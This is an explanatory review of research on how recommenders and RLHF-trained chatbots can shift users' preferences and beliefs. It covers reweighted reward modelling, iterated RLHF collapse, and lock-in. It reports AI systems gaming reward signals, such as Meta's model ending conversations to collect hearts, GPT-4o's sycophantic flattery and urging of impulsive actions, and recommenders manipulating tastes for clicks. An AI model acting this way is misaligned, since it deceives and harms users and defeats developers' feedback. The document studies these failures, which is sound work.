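Carroll and colleagues prove that a system that plans far ahead can get more reward by influencing people's preferences. Their theorem covers cases where a person can be in one of two states, actions have deterministic outcomes, and the person can't return to the original state after leaving it. If the average real-time reward per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy will cause the change. A one-time loss of reward matters less as the horizon grows. For example, if changing someone's tastes loses 50 clicks but then gains 0.1 clicks per recommendation,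 the gains make up for the loss after 500 recommendations.

Some researchers therefore suggest keeping systems short-sighted. A short horizon eliminates some kinds of influence, since a system can't learn a strategy that takes 20 steps if its training covers only 10. But a short horizon can also hide the harm influence does. Suppose ordinary videos earn one point per visit, while a misleading thumbnail earns two points on the first visit and half a point on each later one, because the viewer has lost trust in the site. The misleading thumbnail scores higher over one visit but lower over four or more. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid such clickbait.

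Changing the horizon can therefore replace one problem with another. If a company lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait, its system may learn strategies that take longer to work, such as encouraging compulsive use.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is looking. In 2016, YouTube chose videos by their predicted effect on watch time. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that picks each video greedily, without explicit planning, but uses predicted watch time over the whole session, which depends on the videos it will show later. Each time the company retrains the prediction on new logs and deploys the resulting policy, it completes one round of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning procedure. If the predictions were accurate and users didn't change, the system would eventually reach the same policy as one that plans over the full session. Real predictions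 are imperfect and real users change, so nobody knows how close working systems get to this.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives on small examples, including those about clickbait, the poet and Bob. Several objectives refer to "inaction", meaning what would happen if the system did nothing.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
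| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can reward changing the person |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards such changes even over one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become under inaction | Still pushes the poet into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with preferences required to evolve as under inaction | Often allows only inaction |
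| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Permits clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer selects | The designer may select the wrong version |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version that the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

Natural shifts reward is close to the approach that Carroll and colleagues took in 2022, with its random recommender as an approximation to inaction.

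Their own proposal is the objective in the last row. A policy π qualifies if, for every state θ that the person could reach,

expected total of R_θ under π ≥ expected total of R_θ under inaction

The designer picks a qualifying policy for which switching to any other qualifying policy would either help no version of the person or hurt at least one. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the present Taylor all prefer either career to staying stuck, so the system may encourage Taylor towards either one. With Bob, every other policy is worse than inaction for at least one version of him, so the system may do nothing.

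Each of the eight objectives either permits unwanted influence in some example or is too cautious to be useful. Carroll and colleagues constructed these examples to show that each failure is possible, so we can't infer from them how often it would happen in practice. They also acknowledge that they used their own moral judgement to decide which influence is unwanted.

Inaction is also hard to define for a recommender, because a home page has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If a company counted its existing feed as inaction, and that feed already manipulated people, a new policy could pass the test while manipulating them just as much.

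### Influence that people want

People may use some systems, such as a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot, because they want to change. Carroll and colleagues use the same ratings for Diana as for Bob, but Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone when an AI trainer urges her to exercise. Like the child with the piano lessons, she resists at first and is glad later. An objective based only on those ratings leads to the same policy in both cases, so it can't both protect Bob and encourage Diana. To treat them differently, a designer has to use information that the ratings leave out.

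Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that designers should govern changes in preferences instead of trying to avoid them. In their view, people form many of their preferences through interaction with tools, institutions and one another, so no system that structures such interaction can be neutral. They point out that societies already shape some preferences deliberately, for example through moral education and anti-smoking campaigns. They want AI systems to support changes that people would endorse on reflection and that rest on accurate beliefs, and they want limits on manipulation.

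This describes the difference between Bob and Diana better than a sum of ratings does, but it is harder to turn into a training objective. A limit on influence needs a baseline, which raises the same difficulty as safe shifts. Asking people what they endorse can also affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. A company that earns money from engagement has a reason to decide that the changes it causes are good.

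The right response may depend on why someone's preferences changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's moral judgements vary over time, an AI system should follow some changes and ignore others. If someone's judgements changed because they thought the matter through, the later ones deserve more weight. If the person stopped considering some of the relevant information, the earlier ones may be a better guide. If the variation is random, the system needs methods that tolerate noise. But as the example of items A and B showed, a log may fit several explanations of a change equally well.

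*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population, where the effects of alignment also depend on social networks, differences between people and how quickly their environment changes. A system that keeps serving people's old preferences could then fall behind changes in preferences across a whole society.

Users can also set limits themselves. In the model from *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, someone who never adjusts their behaviour settles at a weighted average of their original opinion and the position of the recommended content. With equal weights, an original opinion of 0.2 and content at 0.8 lead to 0.5. If the person instead clicks less whenever their opinion has moved by more than 0.1, their opinion ends up no higher than 0.3, and they can still use the service. *Reactive Users vs. Social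 Recommender Systems* shows that, under some conditions, people on a social network would prefer this kind of strategy even though they consume less. The strategy requires people to remember what they used to think and to want to stay near it, which the converted Bob would not do.

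## Does a reward model trained on a system's own outputs have the same selection problem?

In RLHF, people usually judge responses that the chatbot wrote. Training then changes what the chatbot writes, so the reward model has to score responses unlike the ones people judged. This can cause errors even if people's preferences never change, so it is simplest to start by assuming that raters' preferences stay fixed.

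The parts of the process correspond closely to those of a recommender:

| Recommender | Chatbot trained with RLHF |
|---|---|
| Item in the catalogue | Possible response to a prompt |
| Recommender policy | The language model, which gives each possible response a probability |
| Exposure | Sampling a response and showing it to a rater |
| Click or star rating | Comparison of two responses, or a rating of one |
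| Log | Stored comparisons and ratings |
| Model that predicts clicks | Reward model |
| Propensity | Probability that the language model writes the response |
| Retraining on a new log | New round of comparisons and reward modelling |

### Accurate only where the old policy produced data

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in 100, 200 or 300 words. People prefer the medium answer to either of the others 80% of the time, and like the short and long ones equally. Before RLHF, the chatbot writes short answers 50% of the time, medium ones 45% and long ones 5%. Its developer samples 10,000 pairs of answers and asks raters to choose between them. About 4,500 pairs contain a short and a medium answer, 500 a short and a long one, and 450 a medium and a long one. In the rest, both answers are the same length.

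Suppose also that the reward model simply adds a fixed number of points for every extra 100 words. The number that best fits these comparisons is about 0.76. The reward model therefore correctly ranks medium answers above short ones, which is the comparison that makes up most of the data, but it also ranks long answers above medium ones. Training on its scores pushes the chatbot towards long answers.

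More comparisons from the same chatbot would not fix this, because ten billion pairs would have the same proportions as 10,000, and so the same best fit. Real reward models are far more flexible than this one, but people's judgements are also far more complicated than a preference about length. The usual result is that the reward model's scores keep rising during training while the quality of the responses, as people judge it, stagnates or falls. Researchers call this overoptimization.

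### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turn this observation into a general argument. Let L_new(R) be the average error of a reward model R on pairs of responses from the current policy. With unlimited data, standard training finds the reward model R_old that has the smallest average error on pairs from the original policy. The current policy needs the model R_new that minimizes L_new, and by definition

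L_new(R_old) ≥ L_new(R_new)

The two sides are equal at the start of RLHF because the two policies are the same. After that they generally differ, so each later training step uses scores from the wrong reward model. Standard RLHF may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training.

The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model reproduces people's preferences exactly. If one did, it would minimize the error on both sets of pairs, and unlimited data from the original policy would be enough to find it. In the example, a reward model that could give medium answers their own score would have needed no correction.

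The most direct remedy is to ask people to compare responses from the current policy, but that takes time and money. Ackermann and colleagues instead reweight the comparisons they already have. Each one gets the weight

[π_new(chosen) × π_new(rejected)] / [π_old(chosen) × π_old(rejected)]

where π is the probability that a policy writes the response. This is the ratio that off-policy correction uses for recommendations, with two responses in place of one item. The probability that a rater prefers the chosen response would appear on both the top and the bottom, so it cancels. That step requires raters to judge a given pair in the same way whichever policy is running.

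Suppose that, in the example, RLHF has reversed the chatbot's habits, so that it writes short answers 5% of the time, medium ones 45% and long ones 50%. Each comparison of a medium and a long answer now has a weight of (0.45 × 0.50) / (0.45 × 0.05) = 10, and each comparison of a short and a medium one has a weight of 0.1. The weighting changes the best fit from 0.76 points per 100 words to −0.76, so the reward model correctly ranks medium answers above long ones, the two kinds the current policy usually writes. But it now wrongly ranks short answers, which the policy rarely writes, above medium ones.

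A developer would therefore have to retrain the reward model after every small change in the policy, which would take too much computation. Ackermann and colleagues instead work in stages. In each stage, they train the policy on 100,000 sampled responses, calculate new weights for the original comparisons, and retrain the reward model. RLHF normally penalizes the policy for moving away from the original language model, which keeps it near responses that the reward model can score accurately. After each stage, Ackermann and colleagues measure this movement from the latest policy instead.

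### What the experiments show about the weights

In the clearest test, a small one, each "response" was a point on a plane and the true reward was a hilly surface. The reward model had four hidden units, too few to represent the whole surface. With standard training, the true reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the original data. With two reweighted reward models, each retrained after 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the optimum.

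In tests on language models, Ackermann and colleagues used a large existing reward model in place of human raters. They used it to label about 278,000 pairs of responses and later to judge the trained models against reference responses from the dataset. The table shows how often each model won.

| Language model and task | Standard RLHF | Three stages with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
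| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs and the others are single runs. The largest gain is partly due to standard RLHF doing worse with Pythia 2.8B than with the smaller Pythia 1B. The method also raised the win rate, from 57.0% to 70.4%, when a different judge, GPT-4.1 nano, supplied both the labels and the verdicts. The method took about 19% longer than standard training.

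It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the weights. The method has the same variance problem as inverse propensity weighting, and long responses make that problem much worse. In the example, 5,450 comparisons of answers with different lengths carry about as much information after weighting as 650 equally weighted ones. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model writes. If a new policy makes every token in two 106-token responses 5% more likely, the weight of that pair is about 31,000. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so if the largest weight is ten times as big, the same guarantee requires a hundred times as many comparisons.

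They therefore flattened the weights in their language model experiments. With p for the probability of the pair, the formula was

weight = [p_new / (0.9 × p_old + 0.1 × p_new)]^0.001

By this formula, no comparison can have a weight above about 1.002, and a pair that the new policy makes 10^40 times less likely still has a weight of 0.91. The comparisons therefore counted almost equally when the reward models in these experiments were trained, which leaves most of the bias that exact weights would remove.

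An experiment on summaries with Pythia 1B separates the effects of some of the method's components. Standard RLHF won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference point of the penalty while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore required no reweighting. The remaining four points come from one run of each method, and some of them may come from switching to a freshly trained reward model whose errors the policy hasn't yet learned to exploit. A run that retrained the reward model with equal weights would help show how much of the gain comes from reweighting.

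### When the policy shapes its next reward model

Many developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model in repeated rounds, which is called iterated RLHF. The current policy then determines what data the next reward model gets, just as a recommender determines its next log. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026; unconnected with the study of X's feed) analyses what happens if the training method ignores this dependence.

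Let θ be the settings of the policy and φ those of the reward model, and let J(θ, φ) be the average score of the policy's responses, minus the usual penalty. Retraining on the policy's responses produces a reward model φ*(θ), which depends on θ. A small change in θ therefore affects the average score in two ways:

total gradient = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ)

The ordinary term, ∂J/∂θ, treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the rest the parameter-steering term. It measures how the policy's responses change the next reward model and how that change affects the policy's scores. Standard RLHF leaves this term out.

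Suppose a reward model correctly gives a plain answer 6 points, but gives a padded answer 8 when it deserves 3, because raters have seen few like it. Standard training moves the policy towards padded answers. Raters then mark them down and the next reward model may score them correctly, but by then the policy has changed and may produce another kind of answer that the reward model overrates. If the reward model is too simple to fit everything, correcting one error can also create another. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse.

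Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adds an approximation of the missing term to each response's score. For ratings of single responses, the addition is

−γ × (score − true rating) × (sensitivity of the score to retraining)

where γ sets the strength. If γ times the sensitivity is 0.5, the padded answer's score falls from 8 to 8 − 0.5 × 5 = 5.5, below the plain answer's 6. An underrated response would gain points in the same way.

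A policy can do better here by taking account of its influence on its own future scores, although doing so led systems to manipulate users in the recommender experiments on planning ahead. Here the raters' judgements stay fixed, so retraining tends to move a wrong score towards the right one. A reward model fitted to ratings by least squares, with an adjustable constant and no other constraints, has an average error of zero on its training data. If all that data comes from the current policy, the policy can't raise its average score after retraining by writing overrated responses. Comparisons give no such guarantee, because they reveal only differences in quality. The exact steering term favours any response that would raise the policy's later scores, deserved or not, and it would also favour changing the raters' judgements if that were possible.

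### How well does the remedy work?

In a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, standard iterated RLHF improved at first but never reached the optimum, while the foresighted version did. But the foresighted version had access to the true ratings. A developer who had these for every response could train on them directly and would not need a reward model. The simulation therefore shows that the missing term matters, but not that developers can supply it.

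Gauthier and colleagues also give a version that doesn't need true ratings to select responses. It estimates the reward model's error from its latest update. The reasoning is that if retraining has just lowered a response's score, the old score was probably too high. In a later check, this estimate had the right sign about 93% of the time.

They compared both versions with standard iterated RLHF on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. In each of 500 rounds, the model wrote eight responses to a prompt, and the method picked one for it to imitate. The reward model then trained on a comparison of that response with one from a frozen copy of Llama. Another language model judged the results on 817 questions designed to test truthfulness. Excluding ties, the version with access to the true preferences beat standard RLHF 63.2% of the time, and the version without access beat it 54.6% of the time.

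The first figure partly reflects extra information, since that version could consult the source of the labels about all eight candidates. The second is the fairer comparison, but the margin was narrow, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. Gauthier and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The stand-in for human preference was also crude. It scored a response by how predictable it was to the frozen Llama model, while the final test measured truthfulness.

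In the neural network simulation, either of two simpler changes also largely eliminated the collapse under standard training, using a larger reward model or keeping all past data instead of only the 50 most recent examples. Keeping the latest 500 did not reliably help. These results suggest that collapse depends heavily on the reward model being too small or training on too little of the past data.

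### Where the comparison with recommenders fails

The selection problem is harder for a language model than for a recommender. A recommender picks from a catalogue, so an engineer can list every item and give each one some chance of appearing. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could write about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but raters could still see only a tiny fraction of the sensible ones. Overlap holds formally, because a language model gives every response a probability above zero, but no dataset will contain most of the responses that a new policy might favour. Many systems also cut off unlikely tokens when generating text, which reduces the probability of some responses to exactly zero.

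A reward model has to generalize from its training comparisons when it scores kinds of responses they didn't include. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train a reward model to represent labelled and unlabelled text in similar ways, using a measure of distance that works even if the two sets don't overlap. The method raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when transferring preferences from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese. It was designed for new languages and tasks, and a policy that learns to exploit the reward model's errors is a harder case.

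Known probabilities make the problem easier. The YouTube team could only estimate its propensities, but a developer who still has the language model that wrote a response can calculate exactly how likely the model was to write it. Ackermann and colleagues name the need for these probabilities as a limitation of their method. Many public datasets combine responses from several models, including some whose probabilities outsiders can't obtain.

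Paid raters usually see both responses and have to choose, which removes much of the ambiguity of a missing click. It also weakens the feedback loop that amplifies popularity. If people like responses A and B equally, each wins about half of the comparisons between them, however often the language model writes A. In the example of the two videos, by contrast, video A gained clicks just because it appeared more often.

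Repeated training on comparisons can still reduce variety, though. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With two possible responses, and a penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy, their update rule becomes

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(β × (share who prefer A − 0.5))

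where β sets the size of each step. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, β is 1 and the model starts by writing each response half the time. It writes A 73% of the time after 10 rounds and 99% after 50, although 40% of people still prefer B. If the penalty always refers to the original model, the share stays at about 52%. The model converges on the response that most people prefer, not on whichever one had early luck, but the minority's choice disappears all the same.

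Measuring the penalty relative to the latest policy also produced most of the gain for Ackermann and colleagues. It seems to have reduced variety only slightly over three stages. Among 20 responses to the same prompt, an average of 11.3 had distinct meanings, compared with 11.9 under standard RLHF. Judging by the equations, variety would fall further over many more rounds, and the policy could cycle indefinitely if preferences were circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

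RLHF's greatest advantage is that developers can sample new responses and have people label them whenever they like. A recommender that explores has to show some users items they probably won't enjoy, whereas a chatbot developer can pay raters to read bad responses that no customer will see. Comparisons of new responses from the current policy supply the missing data directly, so developers don't need extreme weights.

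Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how much this helps, using a large reward model in place of people and a language model with 410 million parameters. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and optimized the policy. After one round, pushing the policy far from the original model made its true score fall below zero. After four rounds, the true score stayed positive at the same distance if each round of optimization restarted from the original model. Training on the comparisons from every round gave the best results, and keeping all past data also helped in the simulation by Gauthier and colleagues. But most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in all of them.

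These advantages shrink when the feedback comes from a chatbot's users. A user typically sees one response and may not click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users like a response and 300 dislike it, but only 2% of those who like it click thumbs-up, while 10% of those who dislike it click thumbs-down. The log then has 14 positive ratings and 30 negative ones, so only 32% of the ratings are positive even though 70% of users liked the response.

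*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies inverse propensity weighting to this case, defining the propensity as the probability that a user gives feedback on a response. In the example, dividing 14 by 0.02 and 30 by 0.10 recovers the 700 and the 300. The paper also corrects for mistakes in the feedback, and reports that the combined method improved results by 49.2% on one safety benchmark. But the language model's own probabilities don't measure how likely a user is to click a button. To learn how that likelihood depends on satisfaction, a developer may need a sample of users who gave a rating whether or not they felt like it, as with the Yahoo song ratings.

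## What changes when the people giving feedback are influenced by the system?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to comment on their business plans. In January they click thumbs-up on half of its answers, and in June on 70%. The answers may have improved, but the chatbot may also have influenced the user in at least three ways.

The chatbot may have started to flatter the user by praising weak plans. The user still wants plans that make money, and would withdraw the thumbs-up if they learned that a plan was bad. Or the chatbot may have changed the user's beliefs, for example by persuading them that advertising matters more than price. The user still wants to make money but now approves of different advice. Finally, the user's preferences may have shifted, so that they now want encouragement more than useful criticism.

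All three would raise the approval rate in the developer's log. Two checks would help to tell them apart:

| Cause of the higher approval | User rates January's answers again in June | User learns that the plans failed |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Gives the same ratings as in January | Withdraws approval of the praise |
| Belief change | Gives different ratings | May drop the new belief |
| Preference shift | Gives different ratings | Still prefers encouragement |

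Recommenders can have all three effects. The misleading thumbnails on YouTube in 2011 got clicks from people whose wants hadn't changed, and the model of readers' opinions by Rossi and colleagues can describe changing beliefs. But the recommender research relevant here is about changing tastes, which is preference shift. A chatbot that wins approval by flattery is a serious but different problem.

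### Training on hearts and thumbs

Most published work on RLHF uses paid raters, but some companies also train chatbots on feedback from their own users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to give it a heart, called a Love Reaction. Only about 0.1% of responses get one.

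The team chose hearts because they predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of responses that a user gave a heart on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The team says the idea of treating such behaviour as a rough measure of preference comes from recommender systems, and cites ByteDance's Monolith as an example.

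One reward model was trained on a million chatbot responses to predict which ones users would give a heart. A response without a heart counted as a negative example, even if the user liked it and didn't bother to react. The reward model was still good at comparing whole chatbots. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts each version produced among real users.

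Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama model. They rewarded all three for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and also rewarded two of them for predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users in a live test.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
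| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million responses instead of 1,000. The largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The responses also became more cheerful.

Some of the gain came from gaming the signal. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The models learned to end conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. The team reduced this by choosing a lower weight, but did not eliminate it.

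OpenAI had a more public failure with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This tendency to agree with and please the user is usually called sycophancy.

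The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and "likely" amplified the problem. The company also found that memory, the feature that carries information about a user between conversations, made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

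Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' response. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Both cases show what happens when a company optimizes for approval, but neither shows that users' preferences changed. Meta's three groups of users saw different responses, so people with unchanged tastes could have given more hearts because the responses were warmer. OpenAI's account describes how the model behaved, not whether users wanted something different afterwards. To detect a change in preferences, a company could give every group the same chatbot at the end of a trial and check whether the groups rated it differently.

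### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study what happens if people and language models influence each other. They hypothesize that the models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs, until a whole population is confident of something false.

In their mathematical model, one language model and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user keeps making noisy measurements of it. The language model also measures the number, combines its measurements with every user's current belief, and sends the result to all the users, who combine it with their own measurements. The language model discounts each user's stated confidence by a factor λ₁, and users discount the language model's by a factor λ₂. The users treat the language model's output as independent evidence, although it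 partly reflects their own earlier beliefs.

On each round trip, the confidence already in circulation is multiplied by (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on a false value if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and finds the true one otherwise. With 100 users and both factors at 0.11, the product is 1.21, so confidence grows by 21% per round trip without any new evidence. After 50 round trips, it has grown nearly 14,000-fold. New measurements arrive only at a steady rate, so they soon count for almost nothing, and the group becomes certain of whatever its early measurements happened to suggest.

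The condition is easy to meet if the language model adds up the confidence of all its users, since with a million users each factor need only exceed 0.001. If it averaged their beliefs instead, λ₁ would be about 1 / (N − 1), and lock-in would require users to trust the language model more than they trust themselves. The formal model leaves out fact-checking and conversations between users. Because it concerns a quantity with a true value, it describes changes in beliefs rather than preferences.

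Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, these simulated people consulted an "authority" played by the same model. They took it for an expert, but it only summarized their own opinions. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. The average opinion on the legacy of US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated people received no outside evidence, and because one model played every part, some of the convergence may reflect that model's leanings.

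For evidence from real use, the researchers analyzed WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They extracted the concepts in the conversations and arranged them in a tree that groups specific concepts into broader and broader clusters. Their main measure of diversity is based on how large a cluster has to be to contain two concepts picked at random. In a tree of a million concepts, diversity is 1 if it typically takes the whole tree to contain both, and 0.5 if it typically takes a cluster of 1,000. The main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

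Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers also examined the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward at all three (p < 0.05 each time), but other measures gave weaker or conflicting results for one of the switches. An analysis that followed 181 to 272 heavy users, depending on the measure, linked version updates to lower diversity on all six measures. Only two of these results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

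A sudden bend at the date of an update is hard to explain by gradual trends, so the updates may well have affected what people typed. Attributing the bend to the feedback loop is much harder. A new version can differ from the old one in style, ability and what it refuses to discuss, and any of these could change users' messages even if the company had trained it on no new human data. The researchers also don't know whether OpenAI trained on conversations from this site, and assume that these resemble OpenAI's other traffic. Finally, the range of subjects people raise with a chatbot doesn't measure what they believe, since a person could ask about fewer moral questions without changing their mind about any of them. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

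### Do assistants change what people want?

Experiments can test influence on users more directly, and many of them measure persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) asked people the same questions about a political issue immediately before and after an exchange with a language model. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour too. These results show that a conversation can change people's attitudes and actions, but not that it changes what they want from an AI system.

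Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, address that question more directly. In two experiments, participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human stranger or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute text conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

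Most of this gap seems to come from the people who talked to a human. By the study's counts, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group initially wanted an AI. The AI group's preferences therefore shifted by only a few points, while the human group's shifted a long way towards humans.

A longer trial, run with OpenAI, gives better evidence of a shift towards AI. In it, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, on topics that depended on their randomly assigned group. Before and after the trial, they said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and separately whether they would choose to discuss them with a human.

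| Daily topics | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All groups | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The non-personal group did not shift, which suggests that the content of the conversations mattered, not just daily use. But the groups differed by up to 11 points at the start, which is a lot for random assignment. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final analysis, and those who dropped out may have differed between groups. The results are also based on what people said they would do.

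Even a lasting change in these answers might not be a preference shift. In the five-minute experiments, people who had wanted a human rated the emotional support an AI can give much more highly afterward, about as highly as people who had chosen AI rated it beforehand. They may have wanted support all along and learned that they could also get it from an AI.

Sycophancy itself may influence people. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with real-world social interactions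 (5.51 against 5.70). The study found no detectable effect on time spent with other people or on intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one might be wrong.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. A company that trained on such choices would tend to select the style that weakened people's preference for human advice. The loop would be complete only if exposure also made people reward sycophancy more strongly, which the experiment did not test.

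A trial of a related trait points the other way. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to form a relationship with the user. People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones by 11 points out of 100 at the first session and by 4 points at the twentieth. Training on newcomers' ratings would therefore reward this trait more than training on experienced users' ratings. The shrinking difference resembles the satiation models more than the models in which interest grows with every click.

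But people's attachment to the chatbot didn't fade along with their enjoyment. Over the four weeks, users of the relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness at the end of conversations, by 6 points on average, and stronger intentions to seek AI companionship in future. This growing wish for something they enjoyed less is perhaps the closest of these results to a preference shift, and it wouldn't show up in the ratings people give after each conversation.

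Other studies found little change. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) resurveyed 530 people who had rated language models and described their ideal AI system two years earlier. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, yet 92% agreed that their old description still reflected their preferences. The share who wanted personalized guidance rose from 42.2% to 49.8%. People may be inclined to agree with their own earlier words, and about two thirds of the original raters did not take part, but the result is still evidence against a large change in how people want AI systems to behave.

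### Paid raters and users

The loop is weaker if the people who rate a chatbot are not the people it influences. Suppose half of all people approve of flattering answers, and months of use would raise this to 60% among regular users. The next reward model would learn from a 60% approval rate if all the raters were regular users, but from a 51% rate if only a tenth were. Paid raters also work from written guidelines, which may limit the effect of their own tastes on the ratings.

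This protection is incomplete. Flattery can mislead a paid rater within a single session, even without any lasting influence. Paid raters can also be users in their own time, as the sixfold rise in daily use among the returning participants in *PRISM-X* suggests. Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed a problem that its test users did not, but experts can also miss what users need. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators often don't share the priorities of the people who use the product.

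When a chatbot is trained on user feedback, its users become the raters, but the feedback loop still usually differs from a recommender's. A click on a tennis video can change that viewer's own home page within minutes, while a heart on a chatbot's response joins a pool of ratings used to train one model for everybody. Qiu and colleagues therefore expect lock-in to affect whole populations, whereas critics of recommenders worry more about separate echo chambers. Pooling also means that a manipulative habit has to work on many people before training reinforces it.

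Memory and personalization make chatbots more like recommenders, because a chatbot can then adapt to one person and keep reinforcing what that person already thinks. So far, the measured effects are small. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Some used a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, some used one that had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, and the rest used an ordinary one. Neither kind of personalization made people feel closer to the chatbot or more comfortable asking it for advice, and neither made them more likely to accept impossible suggestions.

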